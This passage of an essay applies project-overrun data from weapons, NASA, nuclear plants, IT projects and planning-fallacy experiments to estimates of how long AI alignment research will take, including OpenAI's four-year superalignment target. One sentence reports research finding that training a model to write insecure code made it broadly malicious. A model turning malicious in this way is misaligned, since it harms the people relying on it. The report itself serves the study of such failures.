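Government audits provide more recent data on projects closer to research. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review by the US Government Accountability Office, lists 18 major space and aeronautics projects in development. As of January 2026, eleven had essentially no growth in development cost, one had a 4% decrease, and six had increases of between 6% and 64%. Across all 18, the ratio of current to original cost has a geometric mean of 1.11 and a log-spread of 0.18, so both bias and spread are much smaller than for the weapons.

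Many of these projects still have years to run. The four that had finished by April 2026 have a geometric mean of 1.37, against 1.04 for the other fourteen. Four projects are too few to establish a typical overrun, but the gap suggests that the unfinished projects' overruns will grow. The total overrun for current projects can also fall without any project getting cheaper. GAO (2024) reported that NASA's combined overruns had fallen by over $3 billion in a year, partly because two large projects had finished and were no longer counted.

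NASA also sets its baselines after the preliminary design and includes reserves of money and time beyond those the project manager controls, so it has already raised the estimate before GAO starts measuring. The remaining overruns are concentrated in a few projects, as in the IT data. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), most of the major projects completed since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, and three of the 53 projects in its analysis accounted for almost half of the total.

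American weapons programs have improved less at meeting their budgets and schedules. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the costliest programs have consistently exceeded both since 1990. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) compared the latest cost estimates for 72 major programs with those from a year earlier and found 46 increases, 16 decreases and 10 programs with no change. Some of the changes reflect larger orders rather than errors in the estimates, but it is hard to explain nearly three times as many increases as decreases by uncertainty alone.

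Delays take time to show up in official dates. GAO found eight programs that had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without postponing the promised date for a working system. The average time from program start to first use is now just over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise.

The new data also support the link between ambition and delay. The Pentagon has a fast track for programs it intends to complete within five years. Of the 40 programs that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on immature technologies. GAO found that nine programs that started with several such technologies had made limited progress in developing them. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with mature technologies and moved into full production within five years.

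### When planners make the estimate

The weapons and IT data may disagree partly because the estimates come from different stages. Brussell looked for the earliest figures, while the IT figures date from the final decision to go ahead, when planners have usually settled much of the design. Marshall and Meckling believed that most of the error in weapons estimates came from later design changes, and relatively little from mistakes in pricing a fixed design. They mention a guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds and ended up weighing a ton.

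The three ambitious weapons with late estimates fit this explanation, since their estimates together show no bias. Summers' own analysis of the 1950s data fits it too. According to Harman and Henrichsen, he found that estimates made later in a program tended to be closer to the final cost.

Nuclear projects usually cost more than planned, even when the estimate dates from as late as the decision to build. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, compiled such estimates and the resulting costs for 216 completed or nearly completed nuclear projects, mostly power plants, to test the budget for a planned Swiss repository. The median project cost 67% more than planned, and one in five cost at least three times the planned amount. Only about one in twenty met its budget. For the 200 projects with schedule data, the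 median delay was 40% of the planned time.

The consultancy reported percentiles, which give a rough log-spread. A tenth of the projects had cost factors below 1.06 and a tenth had factors above 3.81. The natural log of the ratio of these figures is 1.28. If the logged factors follow a bell curve, the two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the log-spread is about 0.50. The same method gives 0.34 for time.

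The table compares all the data on the same scale. The typical factor is a geometric mean for the weapons and NASA projects, and a median for the others.

| Data | Projects | Source of the estimate | Typical factor | Log-spread | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cost (set B) | 22 | Earliest available | 1.84 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Weapons, time | 10 | Early in development | 1.49 | 0.25 | 72% |
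| Nuclear, cost | 216 | Decision to build | 1.67 | 0.50 | 51% |
| Nuclear, time | 200 | Decision to build | 1.40 | 0.34 | 49% |
| NASA, cost | 18 | After preliminary design | 1.11 | 0.18 | 24% |
| IT, cost | 4,677 | Final business case | 1.0 | Not reported | Near 0% |

The bias share ranges from almost nothing to nearly three quarters, so the history of overruns doesn't support a single answer to whether planners should raise their estimates or only widen them. The typical overrun factors are all below 2, although the seven ambitious weapons with early estimates averaged 3.7. The log-spreads are all below the 1.5 used earlier to illustrate widening, though the tail of the IT projects would produce more extreme overruns than any of these values of *s* suggest.

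In both the weapons and the nuclear data, schedule estimates had a smaller bias than cost estimates, and their errors were less spread out. Applying a multiplier from cost overruns to a completion date will therefore probably push the date too late.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice between raising an estimate and widening it. The Swiss repository will be both a nuclear facility and a deep mine. Oxford Global Projects based its forecast on nuclear projects, although it also had data on 20 deep underground mines, whose median cost overrun was zero. It chose nuclear projects because the overruns of existing waste stores resembled those of power plants more than those of mines, but it had cost data for only 22 waste stores. A planner who chose the mines would have had no reason to raise the median cost estimate.

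### From development to research

All of these projects set out to build something that people already broadly knew how to build. Marshall and Meckling limited their study to what they called operational development, which turns tested ideas or components into useful equipment. It includes designing a jet aircraft but not inventing the first jet engine. They said they left out basic research to keep the study manageable, not because it is less uncertain.

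Much of alignment research is closer to inventing the jet engine than to designing a missile. Bias and spread both increased from small technical advances to large ones, and extending that trend to basic research would mean expecting even more of both. The case for more spread is fairly strong, because researchers who don't yet know what a solution looks like have even less to base an estimate on than the missile designers did.

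The case for more bias is weaker. Marshall and Meckling remarked that one could list many cases in which the best experts failed to see a new idea's potential. Those experts were too pessimistic, unlike the weapons planners. Basic research may therefore produce large errors in both directions, and none of these data can show which direction is more common.

Estimation errors are also harder to count in research. Marshall and Meckling complained that planners often called a weapon "technically feasible" without saying what it would cost or when it would be ready. Nobody can check such a claim, because almost any device that obeys the laws of physics is feasible at some price and some date. Likewise, a researcher who says only that alignment is solvable has given no estimate for an overrun factor to correct.

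## Why estimates come out too low, and which causes are present in alignment research

Using an overrun factor to correct a new estimate makes sense only if whatever caused the past overruns also affects the new one. A contractor who bid low to win the last job will probably do it again, but the contractor's overruns are no reason to double the estimate of a researcher who isn't bidding for anything.

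Estimates come out low when people forecast from their plans, when they benefit from giving a low figure, and when someone picks the most hopeful of several estimates. They also come out low because delays can grow much larger than time savings. Each of these causes is present somewhere in alignment research, but they call for different corrections. Incentives also push some people's estimates up.

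### Forecasting from the plan

People who forecast from a plan imagine the steps that lead to a finished project and usually leave out interruptions. Buehler and colleagues tested this explanation in five studies of university students.

They first telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5, an overrun factor of 1.6. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger. The students missed their dates by an average of 22.6 days, counting early and late finishes alike, and finished an average of 21.6 days late, so nearly all the error came from finishing late.

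Their estimates were still informative, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting a forecast would keep about three quarters of the gap between a student's estimate and the class average.

The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These pessimistic forecasts averaged 48.6 days, which was still a week too short, and fewer than half the students finished by the date they had given. The pessimistic forecasts removed about two thirds of the bias, but the average size of the error hardly changed, at 23.2 days. Many of the original estimates had been only a few days off, and a minority had been far too early. Moving all the dates later improved the forecasts for the very late students but worsened many of the good estimates.

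Raising an estimate therefore corrects the average of many forecasts without making any particular forecast more accurate. It can still help someone who has to meet a deadline. Only 30% of students finished by the date they gave as their best estimate, while 49% finished by their pessimistic date.

Everyday tasks produced a similar bias. Students took 10.7 days to finish coursework that they had expected to take 5.8, and 9.2 days to finish jobs such as fixing a bicycle that they had expected to take 5.0. They were 70 to 74% sure of meeting their dates and met about 40% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made equally optimistic forecasts, so they probably weren't trying to impress anyone.

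Buehler and colleagues had 78 students say their thoughts aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience, mostly of finishing on time. The students could remember being late, but they blamed one-off causes for their own lateness more often than for a friend's.

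Remembering past delays wasn't enough to correct the forecasts. In the fourth study, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those who simply made a forecast expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Those who first recalled similar assignments were still a day too optimistic. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. This removed the bias, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, with an average error of 1.9 days compared with 1.8 for the students who simply made a forecast.

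Even that success does not clearly support the outside view. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise much earlier, so predictions based only on those memories would have been far too pessimistic.

Other people's forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 new participants information about students from the fourth study and asked when those students would finish. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. Observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often as the students did, but they were no more accurate. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took. That is safer than asking for a forecast, which may be too long.

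Newer work mostly supports these results, though much of it comes from the same research group. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), a dissertation supervised by Buehler, reports two studies in which 322 people said how late they usually finished. Knowing this did not make their next forecast less optimistic. In four further studies with 1,425 participants, having people base a forecast on how their past projects had turned out reduced the bias in three. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) found that people predicted later finishing times if they planned from the finished task back to the present. It also cites evidence that making a plan more detailed can make the forecast more optimistic, so drawing up a fuller roadmap could make an alignment estimate less accurate.

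In *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*, König, Wirz and colleagues tested whether people can apply what they learn from one task to a different one. They had 63 students build a Lego bird and color in a dinosaur, in either order. Students who judged how long the first task had taken underestimated the second by less. This gives some support to the idea that alignment researchers can learn from overruns in unrelated projects, although tasks of under half an hour differ greatly from a research program.

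Planning bias is probably present wherever alignment researchers forecast from their own agendas, meaning planned series of results that they hope will add up to a solution. The junior researchers in Raemon's puzzle exercise trusted their own doubtful assumptions, much like the students in Buehler and colleagues' studies. Those students overran their estimates by factors of about 1.2 to 1.8 when nobody prompted them to use their past experience. A researcher's estimate for their own agenda should therefore be raised.

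The argument doesn't apply to a critic who expects alignment to take forty years because every existing agenda looks inadequate. The critic is judging other people's plans and may not have made the error that multiplying the forecast by 1.5 would correct. The results from the student observers don't prove that critics are too pessimistic either, because Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic whenever a task takes longer than similar tasks did before.

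### Long tasks, short tasks and the wording of the question

Planning does not always lower estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research and found that time predictions were typically off by 20 to 30%, but were too high about as often as too low. In software development, people estimated small jobs correctly or overestimated them, but among projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

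Alignment will take far more than 100 hours, so this pattern seems to favour raising estimates. But part of it may be a statistical illusion. Suppose several programmers each do the same job, with an estimate of 100 hours. The unlucky ones take 130 hours and the lucky ones take 70. If we sort these jobs by actual hours, the "large" ones overran and the "small" ones finished early, even though the job was the same. Sorting by estimated hours creates the opposite illusion. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found worse underestimation for larger projects, while those that measured it by the estimate found little or no such trend.

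Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the size of the task, and they suggest that a smaller version of the effect is real. In one experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had appeared. They made 847 milliseconds too short when it was the longest time in the set, and too long a week later when it was the shortest in a new set. People seem to pull their estimates toward the middle of the range they are used to.

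An alignment researcher whose past projects each took six months might therefore underestimate a problem that takes decades, while someone who compares alignment with fusion power might overestimate it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen don't know whether the effect matters for large projects, and extending a result from durations of under a second to thirty years would be rash.

Experience with a task doesn't reliably prevent underestimates. Pianists overestimated by 48% how long they would take to play pieces they had recently learned, and underestimated by 19% for pieces they knew extremely well. But people who had never tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, were more optimistic about it than people who had. Nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people, and these results don't show whether that inexperience should raise or lower the estimate.

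The form of a question can affect an estimate as much as the task does. Software professionals in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's study expected to complete about 20% of a project when given 20 hours, while others given 100 hours expected to complete 50%. The shorter limit doubled the amount of work they expected to do per hour. Discussions of alignment often start from a deadline and ask whether researchers can finish by then. That wording probably produces more optimistic answers than asking how long the work will take, and the effect should be strongest when the deadline is close.

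People also shift their estimates toward numbers they have already heard. Software professionals who knew nothing of a client's expectations gave a median estimate of 160 hours for one job. The median was 300 hours among those told that the client expected 800, and 100 among those told 40, though they were instructed to ignore the client's figure. Researchers who constantly hear forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive may shift their estimates toward those dates, which would make the estimates too short or too long depending on whose forecasts they hear.

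Wiese and colleagues note that the optimistic bias is stronger for finishing dates than for working time, because interruptions and competing work delay a date without adding to the task. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in surgery in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*. Over 759 operations, nine surgeons estimated their operating time without clear bias but underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3%.

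Weapons and nuclear projects overran their costs more than their schedules. Managers of large projects can sometimes spend more to protect a date, but students with an unfinished thesis cannot. A small alignment team probably resembles the students. A laboratory that can assign hundreds of AI agents to the problem may be more like a weapons program, in which case it should expect its total effort to overrun more than its schedule.

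### Who gains from a low or a high estimate

The 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer cost close to €1 billion. Local authorities, who would receive most of the benefits and pay little of the cost, had early on estimated €100 million. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen use the case to show how an incentive to get a project approved can lower an estimate, whether or not anyone lies.

Norwegian road projects may show the same thing on a larger scale. On average, 31 large projects had no overrun against the budgets set when work began, but cost 53% more than the figures parliament saw when it decided whether to build them. Deception could explain the difference, but design changes between the two dates could also have raised the cost. In a survey of IT professionals, 66% admitted to lying about cost or time predictions, while participants in another small study thought outright distortion was rare. Halkjelsvik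 and Jørgensen conclude that people certainly do lie to get projects started, but that nobody has shown this to be the main cause of low time estimates.

Incentives can also make honest people's estimates too low. In an origami experiment, some participants could win money for being among the fastest. They predicted shorter times than the others did but took just as long. A researcher who badly wants alignment solved soon could likewise underestimate the time it will take without intending to mislead.

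Other incentives push estimates up. Waiters exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers who wait longer than promised get angry. In another experiment, people who could earn a few dollars for an accurate prediction predicted longer times and were less accurate than people offered nothing.

In alignment, different people gain from different estimates of the effort required. An AI company that wants to keep building more capable systems benefits if people believe the safety work is nearly done, while campaigners for a pause benefit if people believe it will take decades. A grant applicant has reason to describe alignment as a huge problem, to justify funding, and their own project as achievable within a two-year grant. These are inferences from who stands to gain, and they don't show how far anyone's estimate has moved.

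Contractors have to answer to the customer when a job runs late. Someone who says that alignment will take three years, or fifty, may never face consequences for being wrong, so little discourages them from exaggerating in either direction.

Incentives therefore bias each speaker's estimates and make estimates vary across the field. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would make sense only if everyone gained from giving low estimates. Adjusting by source is better, which means raising a company's estimate of its own safety work and treating a campaigner's long estimate with equal suspicion. But without a record of completed alignment projects, the size of either adjustment is a guess.

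### Picking the most hopeful plan

Unbiased estimates can still lead to overruns if someone chooses among them. Suppose three approaches to alignment would each take ten years, and the people working on each are equally likely to estimate five, ten or twenty years. Each estimate is then as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. A laboratory backs the approach with the shortest estimate.

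Of the 27 equally likely combinations of estimates, 19 include at least one estimate of five years, so the laboratory has a 70% chance of choosing a plan that will take twice as long as estimated. The geometric mean of the overrun factor is 1.6, but it would be 1 if the laboratory chose at random. With ten approaches to choose from, the chance of picking a five-year estimate rises to 98%.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the item. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen quote a software manager who complained that his company won contracts only when it had been too optimistic about the work. Jørgensen argues in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* that the problem can arise wherever people choose between alternatives by estimated cost or effort, not only in bidding.

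The effect can be large enough to explain many real overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, added unbiased random errors to the costs and benefits of 461 proposed Swedish transport projects, then selected the 100 that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. On average, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 30% more when it was 0.5.

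Eliasson and Fosgerau were replying to Bent Flyvbjerg, who had argued that honest mistakes would scatter around zero, so persistent overruns must come from misrepresentation. Their simulation shows that persistent overruns can occur without misrepresentation, though they point out that it doesn't show that planners are honest.

They also prove that a stricter standard for choosing projects makes the bias worse. A near deadline for alignment could act as a strict standard. If a laboratory considers only plans estimated to take six years or less, every plan it accepts in the ten-year example will have an estimate of five years but take ten. The laboratory's estimates will therefore be least accurate when a delay would do the most harm.

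Adding the same percentage to every estimate would not change which plan looks quickest. Eliasson and Fosgerau make this point about transport projects, and add that the correction still gives a more realistic total budget. In alignment, such an increase could change whether developers expect to finish in time, and so whether they slow down.

Choosing a short estimate is sometimes right, because some plans really are quicker. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations, the bias shrank as the true differences between projects grew. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen took bids from seven software companies and found that the lowest bidder by far, at 18% of the median, was the most competent and finished on time. A low bid can also come from ignorance. Of 35 companies that bid for another project, the 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of the work bid about 70% more than the rest. Software clients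 can look at a company's past work to tell skill from ignorance, but no alignment team has a finished solution to show.

Choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates favors underestimates, and the right correction depends on how uncertain the estimates were and how many there were to choose from. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest adding about 15% when five to ten companies compete for a typical software job. Alignment estimates disagree by far more than software bids, which is a reason for a larger correction to the estimate for any plan that won support because it looked quick.

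An estimate needs no such correction if nobody chose it for being short. Choosing the longest estimate creates the opposite bias. A journalist who quotes the gloomiest of the three teams in the example has a 70% chance of reporting twenty years for work that will take ten. Worried people also select themselves into the field, which could push estimates up.

### Delays that outgrow savings

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen use a run in the wind to explain why a project's slow periods outweigh its fast ones. A runner at five metres per second covers 200 metres in 40 seconds. If a headwind slows the first half to four metres per second and a tailwind speeds up the second half to six, the run takes 41.7 seconds. The headwind adds more time than the tailwind saves because the runner spends longer in it.

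Delays can also multiply. If administration takes up a fixed share of a project, extra construction work brings extra administration. Adding people also creates more coordination work. In an experiment with Lego, teams of four used up to 50% more total working time than teams of two. An estimate in researcher-years that suits today's small alignment teams may therefore be too low for a much larger workforce, even if that workforce finishes sooner.

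Estimates come out low when people report the most likely time from the resulting lopsided distribution and treat it as the middle of the range. The lopsidedness alone doesn't bias them.

In the lognormal model, the gap between the most likely time and the median depends on the log-spread *s*:

median = most likely time × exp(*s*²)

If a researcher says alignment will most likely take ten years, the median is 12.8 years when *s* is 0.5, 27 years when *s* is 1, and 95 years when *s* is 1.5. Widening an estimate around its most likely value therefore also raises its median, sometimes by much more than any overrun factor in the record.

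Time forecasts also have the overly narrow ranges that Kahneman and Tversky reported. In one study of software tasks, described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, only 57% of actual times fell inside ranges meant to hold 98% of them. An *s* taken from a researcher's own stated range is therefore probably too small.

Alignment research can suffer long delays, so its estimates need a long upper tail. This cause also justifies a higher median if the researcher reported the most likely time, which needs the correction above, but not if the researcher reported a median, which already allows for it. Many people who give a date for solving alignment don't say which they mean, and at an *s* of 1 the two readings imply medians that differ by a factor of 2.7.

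## Applying an overrun factor to present alignment estimates

Planners can correct a new estimate for past overruns with a procedure called reference class forecasting. The procedure needs an estimate that states what will be finished and how long it will take, and alignment researchers have published very few of these. The most definite is a 2023 plan in which the AI company OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline.

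### Reference class forecasting

Oxford Global Projects used the method for the Swiss repository in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, calculates how far each one overran, and sorts the overruns from smallest to largest. If the new project seems no more and no less risky than the others, its correction comes straight from this list. A client who accepts a 50% chance of running late adds the overrun in the middle. A client who accepts only a 20% chance adds the overrun that four projects in five stayed within. The consultancy's nuclear projects give these additions:

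| Accepted chance of overrun | Added to cost | Added to schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 20% | 202% | 104% |
| 10% | 281% | 145% |
| 5% | 427% | 163% |

The top row of the same table raises the estimate, and the distance between the rows shows how wide the forecast should be. Buyers of large one-off projects often choose the 20% row, according to Oxford Global Projects, and decision makers on High Speed 2, a British railway, asked for 5%. A late solution to alignment could do far more harm than a late railway, so a government using such a table would have reason to choose a row near the bottom.

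A forecaster who thinks the new project is less risky than the others can use a smaller addition. Oxford Global Projects wants hard evidence of the lower risk, because otherwise the optimism that the method removed will return.

The evidence that the method reduces bias is fairly good. Friesdorf credits it with success on large infrastructure projects, citing work by Flyvbjerg, its best-known advocate. Friesdorf's own studies of personal projects found less bias in three cases out of four. In those studies, the method looked most promising when people recalled how much later than expected they had finished, and was less useful when they recalled how close they had come to a deadline. But less bias doesn't guarantee better individual forecasts, and none of these studies tested the method on research whose goal nobody had reached before.

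### The estimates that exist

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. They would consider the problem solved only if they could also convince other researchers that it was.

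OpenAI's plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale. According to AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview with Leike, the four years covered both building this AI and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious", and Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely" to work.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, once both leaders had left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised.

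Leike moved to Anthropic, another AI company. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever but still called the superintelligence problem unsolved and gave no date for solving it. Leike's team had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress. The essay also sets a nearer goal of building an automated researcher that people can trust more than themselves to work out how to align superintelligence. In 2023, building that researcher was the first half of OpenAI's four-year plan. OpenAI's overrun factor should therefore be based on the 2023 definition of success, because otherwise the project could appear to finish on time after delivering half of what it promised.

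Other researchers describe the difficulty of alignment by comparison. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale that runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo moon program and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and somewhat doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP. Hubinger also gives numbers, such as a 20 to 25% chance, as of early 2024, that training AI on long real-world tasks would lead to catastrophe, but these are estimates of how likely a danger is rather than how much work would remove it.

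The most pessimistic people give no figures for the work either. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, which implies that alignment will take longer than that, but not how much longer. In an August 2026 debate transcribed in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky put superalignment "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

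Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI before Leike's team existed. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he says he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during very rapid progress. An overrun factor can't correct Christiano's estimate, because it is a probability and includes no planned time or effort to multiply.

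### An estimate in person-years

*How hard a problem is alignment* (Roger, 2026) is a rare attempt to count the work, with rough figures from language models for each example on Olah's scale. By this count, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million over 69 years. Alignment has so far received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000.

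Roger's gut feeling is that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding laborious detail work that AI might take over. The 10% figure implies a total of about 100,000 person-years. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. Much of this spread comes from counting the work already done. When the language models searched beyond the main dataset, ChatGPT's estimates were about twice Claude's, and Roger could find no clear reason for the difference.

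An estimate of effort becomes a date only with an assumption about the workforce. Roger assumes that the field grows by 20% a year. If it has done so for a long time, the total work it has ever done also grows by 20% a year, and the time left is

years left = ln(total work / work done so far) / ln(1.2)

With a tenth of the work done, that is 12.6 years. If the total is 2.5 times what Roger thinks, the field would need 17.7 years, so an overrun factor of 2.5 in effort becomes a factor of only 1.4 in calendar time. Each doubling of the total adds 3.8 years, because the extra work falls to a much larger workforce. Multiplying the 12.6 years by 2.5 would give more than 31 years, which greatly overcorrects.

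If the field grew by 50% a year, as Roger would like, the wait would fall further, from 12.6 years to about 7.5.

The formula treats every person-year as equally useful, which is doubtful because some results have to come before others and large teams lose time to coordination. AI assistance, by contrast, makes each person-year more useful. Leike reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers would have given up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they judged correctly, the tools made each remaining person at least 11 to 33% more productive, and a count of people already understates the work being done.

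### Correcting the four-year target

OpenAI's target is in calendar time, so a schedule overrun factor applies to it directly. The table uses factors from past projects, with time counted from July 2023.

| Comparison | Factor | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects, median cost | 1.0 | Mid-2027 |
| Nuclear projects, median time | 1.4 | Early 2029 |
| Weapons, typical time | 1.5 | Mid-2029 |
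| Nuclear projects, time with a 20% chance of overrun | 2.04 | Late summer 2031 |
| Weapons needing a large technical advance, typical cost | 2.5 | Mid-2033 |

The date varies by six years depending on the class and the level of confidence. The first and last rows apply cost factors to a schedule, and the last probably overstates the delay as a result. The three schedule factors differ much less, and among them the choice between a 50% and a 20% chance of overrun matters more than the choice between nuclear plants and weapons.

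Even a small correction for overruns matters if the deadline is close. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence will arrive within a year of the November 2026 interview. In that case, a solution would be needed by November 2027, and an overrun of about 9% on OpenAI's target would make it too late.

By December 2026, 85% of the four years had passed with the problem unsolved. No project in the nuclear class finished more than 15% early, so a nuclear planner at this stage would have learned almost nothing from the work being unfinished. In some other fields, it would be a bad sign.

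A stronger reason to distrust the corrected dates is that OpenAI abandoned its plan. The four-year estimate assumed a large share of the company's computing power, which the team apparently never got. If someone solves the problem in 2031, the overrun factor will be about 2, but that figure will reflect both a possible misjudgment of the problem and a decision to stop funding the work. The weapons record is similarly mixed because it includes the effects of design changes that the first planners left out of their estimates. A planner who wants to know when the work will be finished can reasonably use factors that include the effects of broken commitments, but someone estimating how hard the problem is should try to exclude those effects.

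OpenAI may also have meant four years as an ambitious target that it had less than an even chance of meeting. A typical overrun factor would then raise the estimate too little, unless the planners in the reference class also set targets they expected to miss.

### Correcting the same error twice

If an estimate already allows for overruns, multiplying it by the full overrun factor counts them twice. Kahneman's textbook team took four times as long as it had planned. Multiplying Fox's estimate of seven to ten years by 4 would have predicted 28 to 40 years for a book that took eight. Only the team's plan needed that correction, because Fox's estimate already came from the outside view.

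Cost estimates for the Swiss repository raised the same issue. The operators' 2016 cost study already included a 12.5% supplement for optimism, and the study and the authorities recommended total contingencies of 23 to 46%. The Swiss energy foundation that commissioned Oxford Global Projects had previously called for a 100% surcharge. The consultancy put the cost at about CHF 14 billion for a 50% chance of staying within budget, compared with the government's figure of CHF 12 billion. The CHF 14 billion includes a 67% addition, so its base without any allowance must be about CHF 8.4 billion. Adding 67% to the government's CHF 12 billion would have counted the same risk twice and given CHF 20 billion.

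People who favor raising estimates can reply that planners' own allowances are usually too small. The Swiss case supports them. The government's figure was about 1.43 times the base, which by the nuclear record gave it only about a 40% chance of being enough. The remedy is to apply whatever part of the correction is missing:

remaining factor = factor from the class / allowance already made

For the repository this is 1.67 / 1.43, or about 1.17, which takes CHF 12 billion to CHF 14 billion.

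This division works only if the class factor was measured from estimates without padding. NASA's baselines include reserves, and its finished projects still overran them by a typical factor of 1.37. A planner whose estimate has similar reserves should apply that factor in full, because it was measured from estimates that were already padded.

OpenAI's target shows little sign of an allowance for overruns. The company based its optimism on promising ideas, early experiments and better ways to measure progress, which are all inside-view evidence. Roger's estimate instead comes from comparing alignment with steam engines and rockets at similar amounts of effort. Roger also invokes the old joke that the first 80% of a job takes 80% of the time and the other 20% takes another 80%, which implies an overrun factor of 1.6. If Roger's estimate already includes that full factor, a class factor of 1.5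 would require no further increase, while a class factor of 2.5 would require multiplying the estimate by about 1.6.

In practice nobody can tell how much the joke influenced a gut feeling of 10%. Roger also suspects that years of deliberately imagining the worst had made earlier forecasts of disaster too gloomy, since new evidence kept lowering them. That is another form of padding, and people rarely state its size. Researchers could make their estimates much easier to correct by publishing separate figures for the plan as it stands and for the padding they have added.

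### Disputes over the class

Alignment slightly resembles many kinds of project, so people can choose a reference class that gives the answer they already believe. An optimist could point to IT projects, whose median cost overrun is zero, and a pessimist could point to the most ambitious missile projects or to P versus NP, which has been open for 55 years.

Machine learning itself seems the natural field from which to take an overrun factor, and it may favor the optimist. Cotra's 2020 forecast for AGI now looks too late, which would correspond to a factor below 1. Researchers have also made quick progress on some alignment problems. In February 2025, they found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general, and Roger notes that by June three papers had explained the effect and shown how to reverse it. But nobody had estimated beforehand how long that would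 take, so it has no overrun factor. Cotra was also forecasting the progress of a whole industry, so she had no project plan to be optimistic about.

Statistical tests can only partly settle which projects belong in a reference class. Oxford Global Projects put nuclear plants and waste stores in one class because it found no significant difference between their overruns, but with only 11 stores for high-level waste, its test was unlikely to detect one. It also found no significant difference in cost overruns between those stores and ordinary underground mines. For schedule overruns, it found no significant difference between nuclear projects and mines, and it left mines out of the schedule class mainly to match the cost class.

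Roger's placement of alignment on Olah's scale is more informative, because it compares fields after the same amount of work. After about 10,000 person-years, steam safety had reached the 1880s and was close to finished. Rocketry had reached 1950, when engineers were still improving the German V-2 missile. Roger thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at that point and more advanced than rocketry was. That leaves a wide range for the total effort alignment will need. If the workforce grew 20% a year, the field would reach the upper figure for steam safety in about six years and the Apollo total in about 32, when its workforce would have to be more than 300 times today's size.

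The comparison also assumes that present work counts toward the solution. People who place alignment near P versus NP often deny this. They think aligning superintelligence needs an idea that few or no researchers are working on, so the person-years already spent are a poor guide to how much work is left. Roger doubts that alignment needs such an idea, because safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions and patching the holes. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether alignment needs a new idea or patient engineering than on whether its planners resemble missile contractors or software managers.

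Forecasters can limit cherry-picking by choosing the reference class before looking up its overruns, and by basing the choice on how people made their estimates. If a laboratory has announced a date from its own research plan, the best comparison is with other organizations that did the same when their technology was immature. OpenAI's target is therefore closer to the early weapons estimates than to estimates for IT projects with a finished business case. This method doesn't apply to a critic's guess that alignment will take fifty years, because the critic has no plan that could overrun.

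### Averaging over several classes

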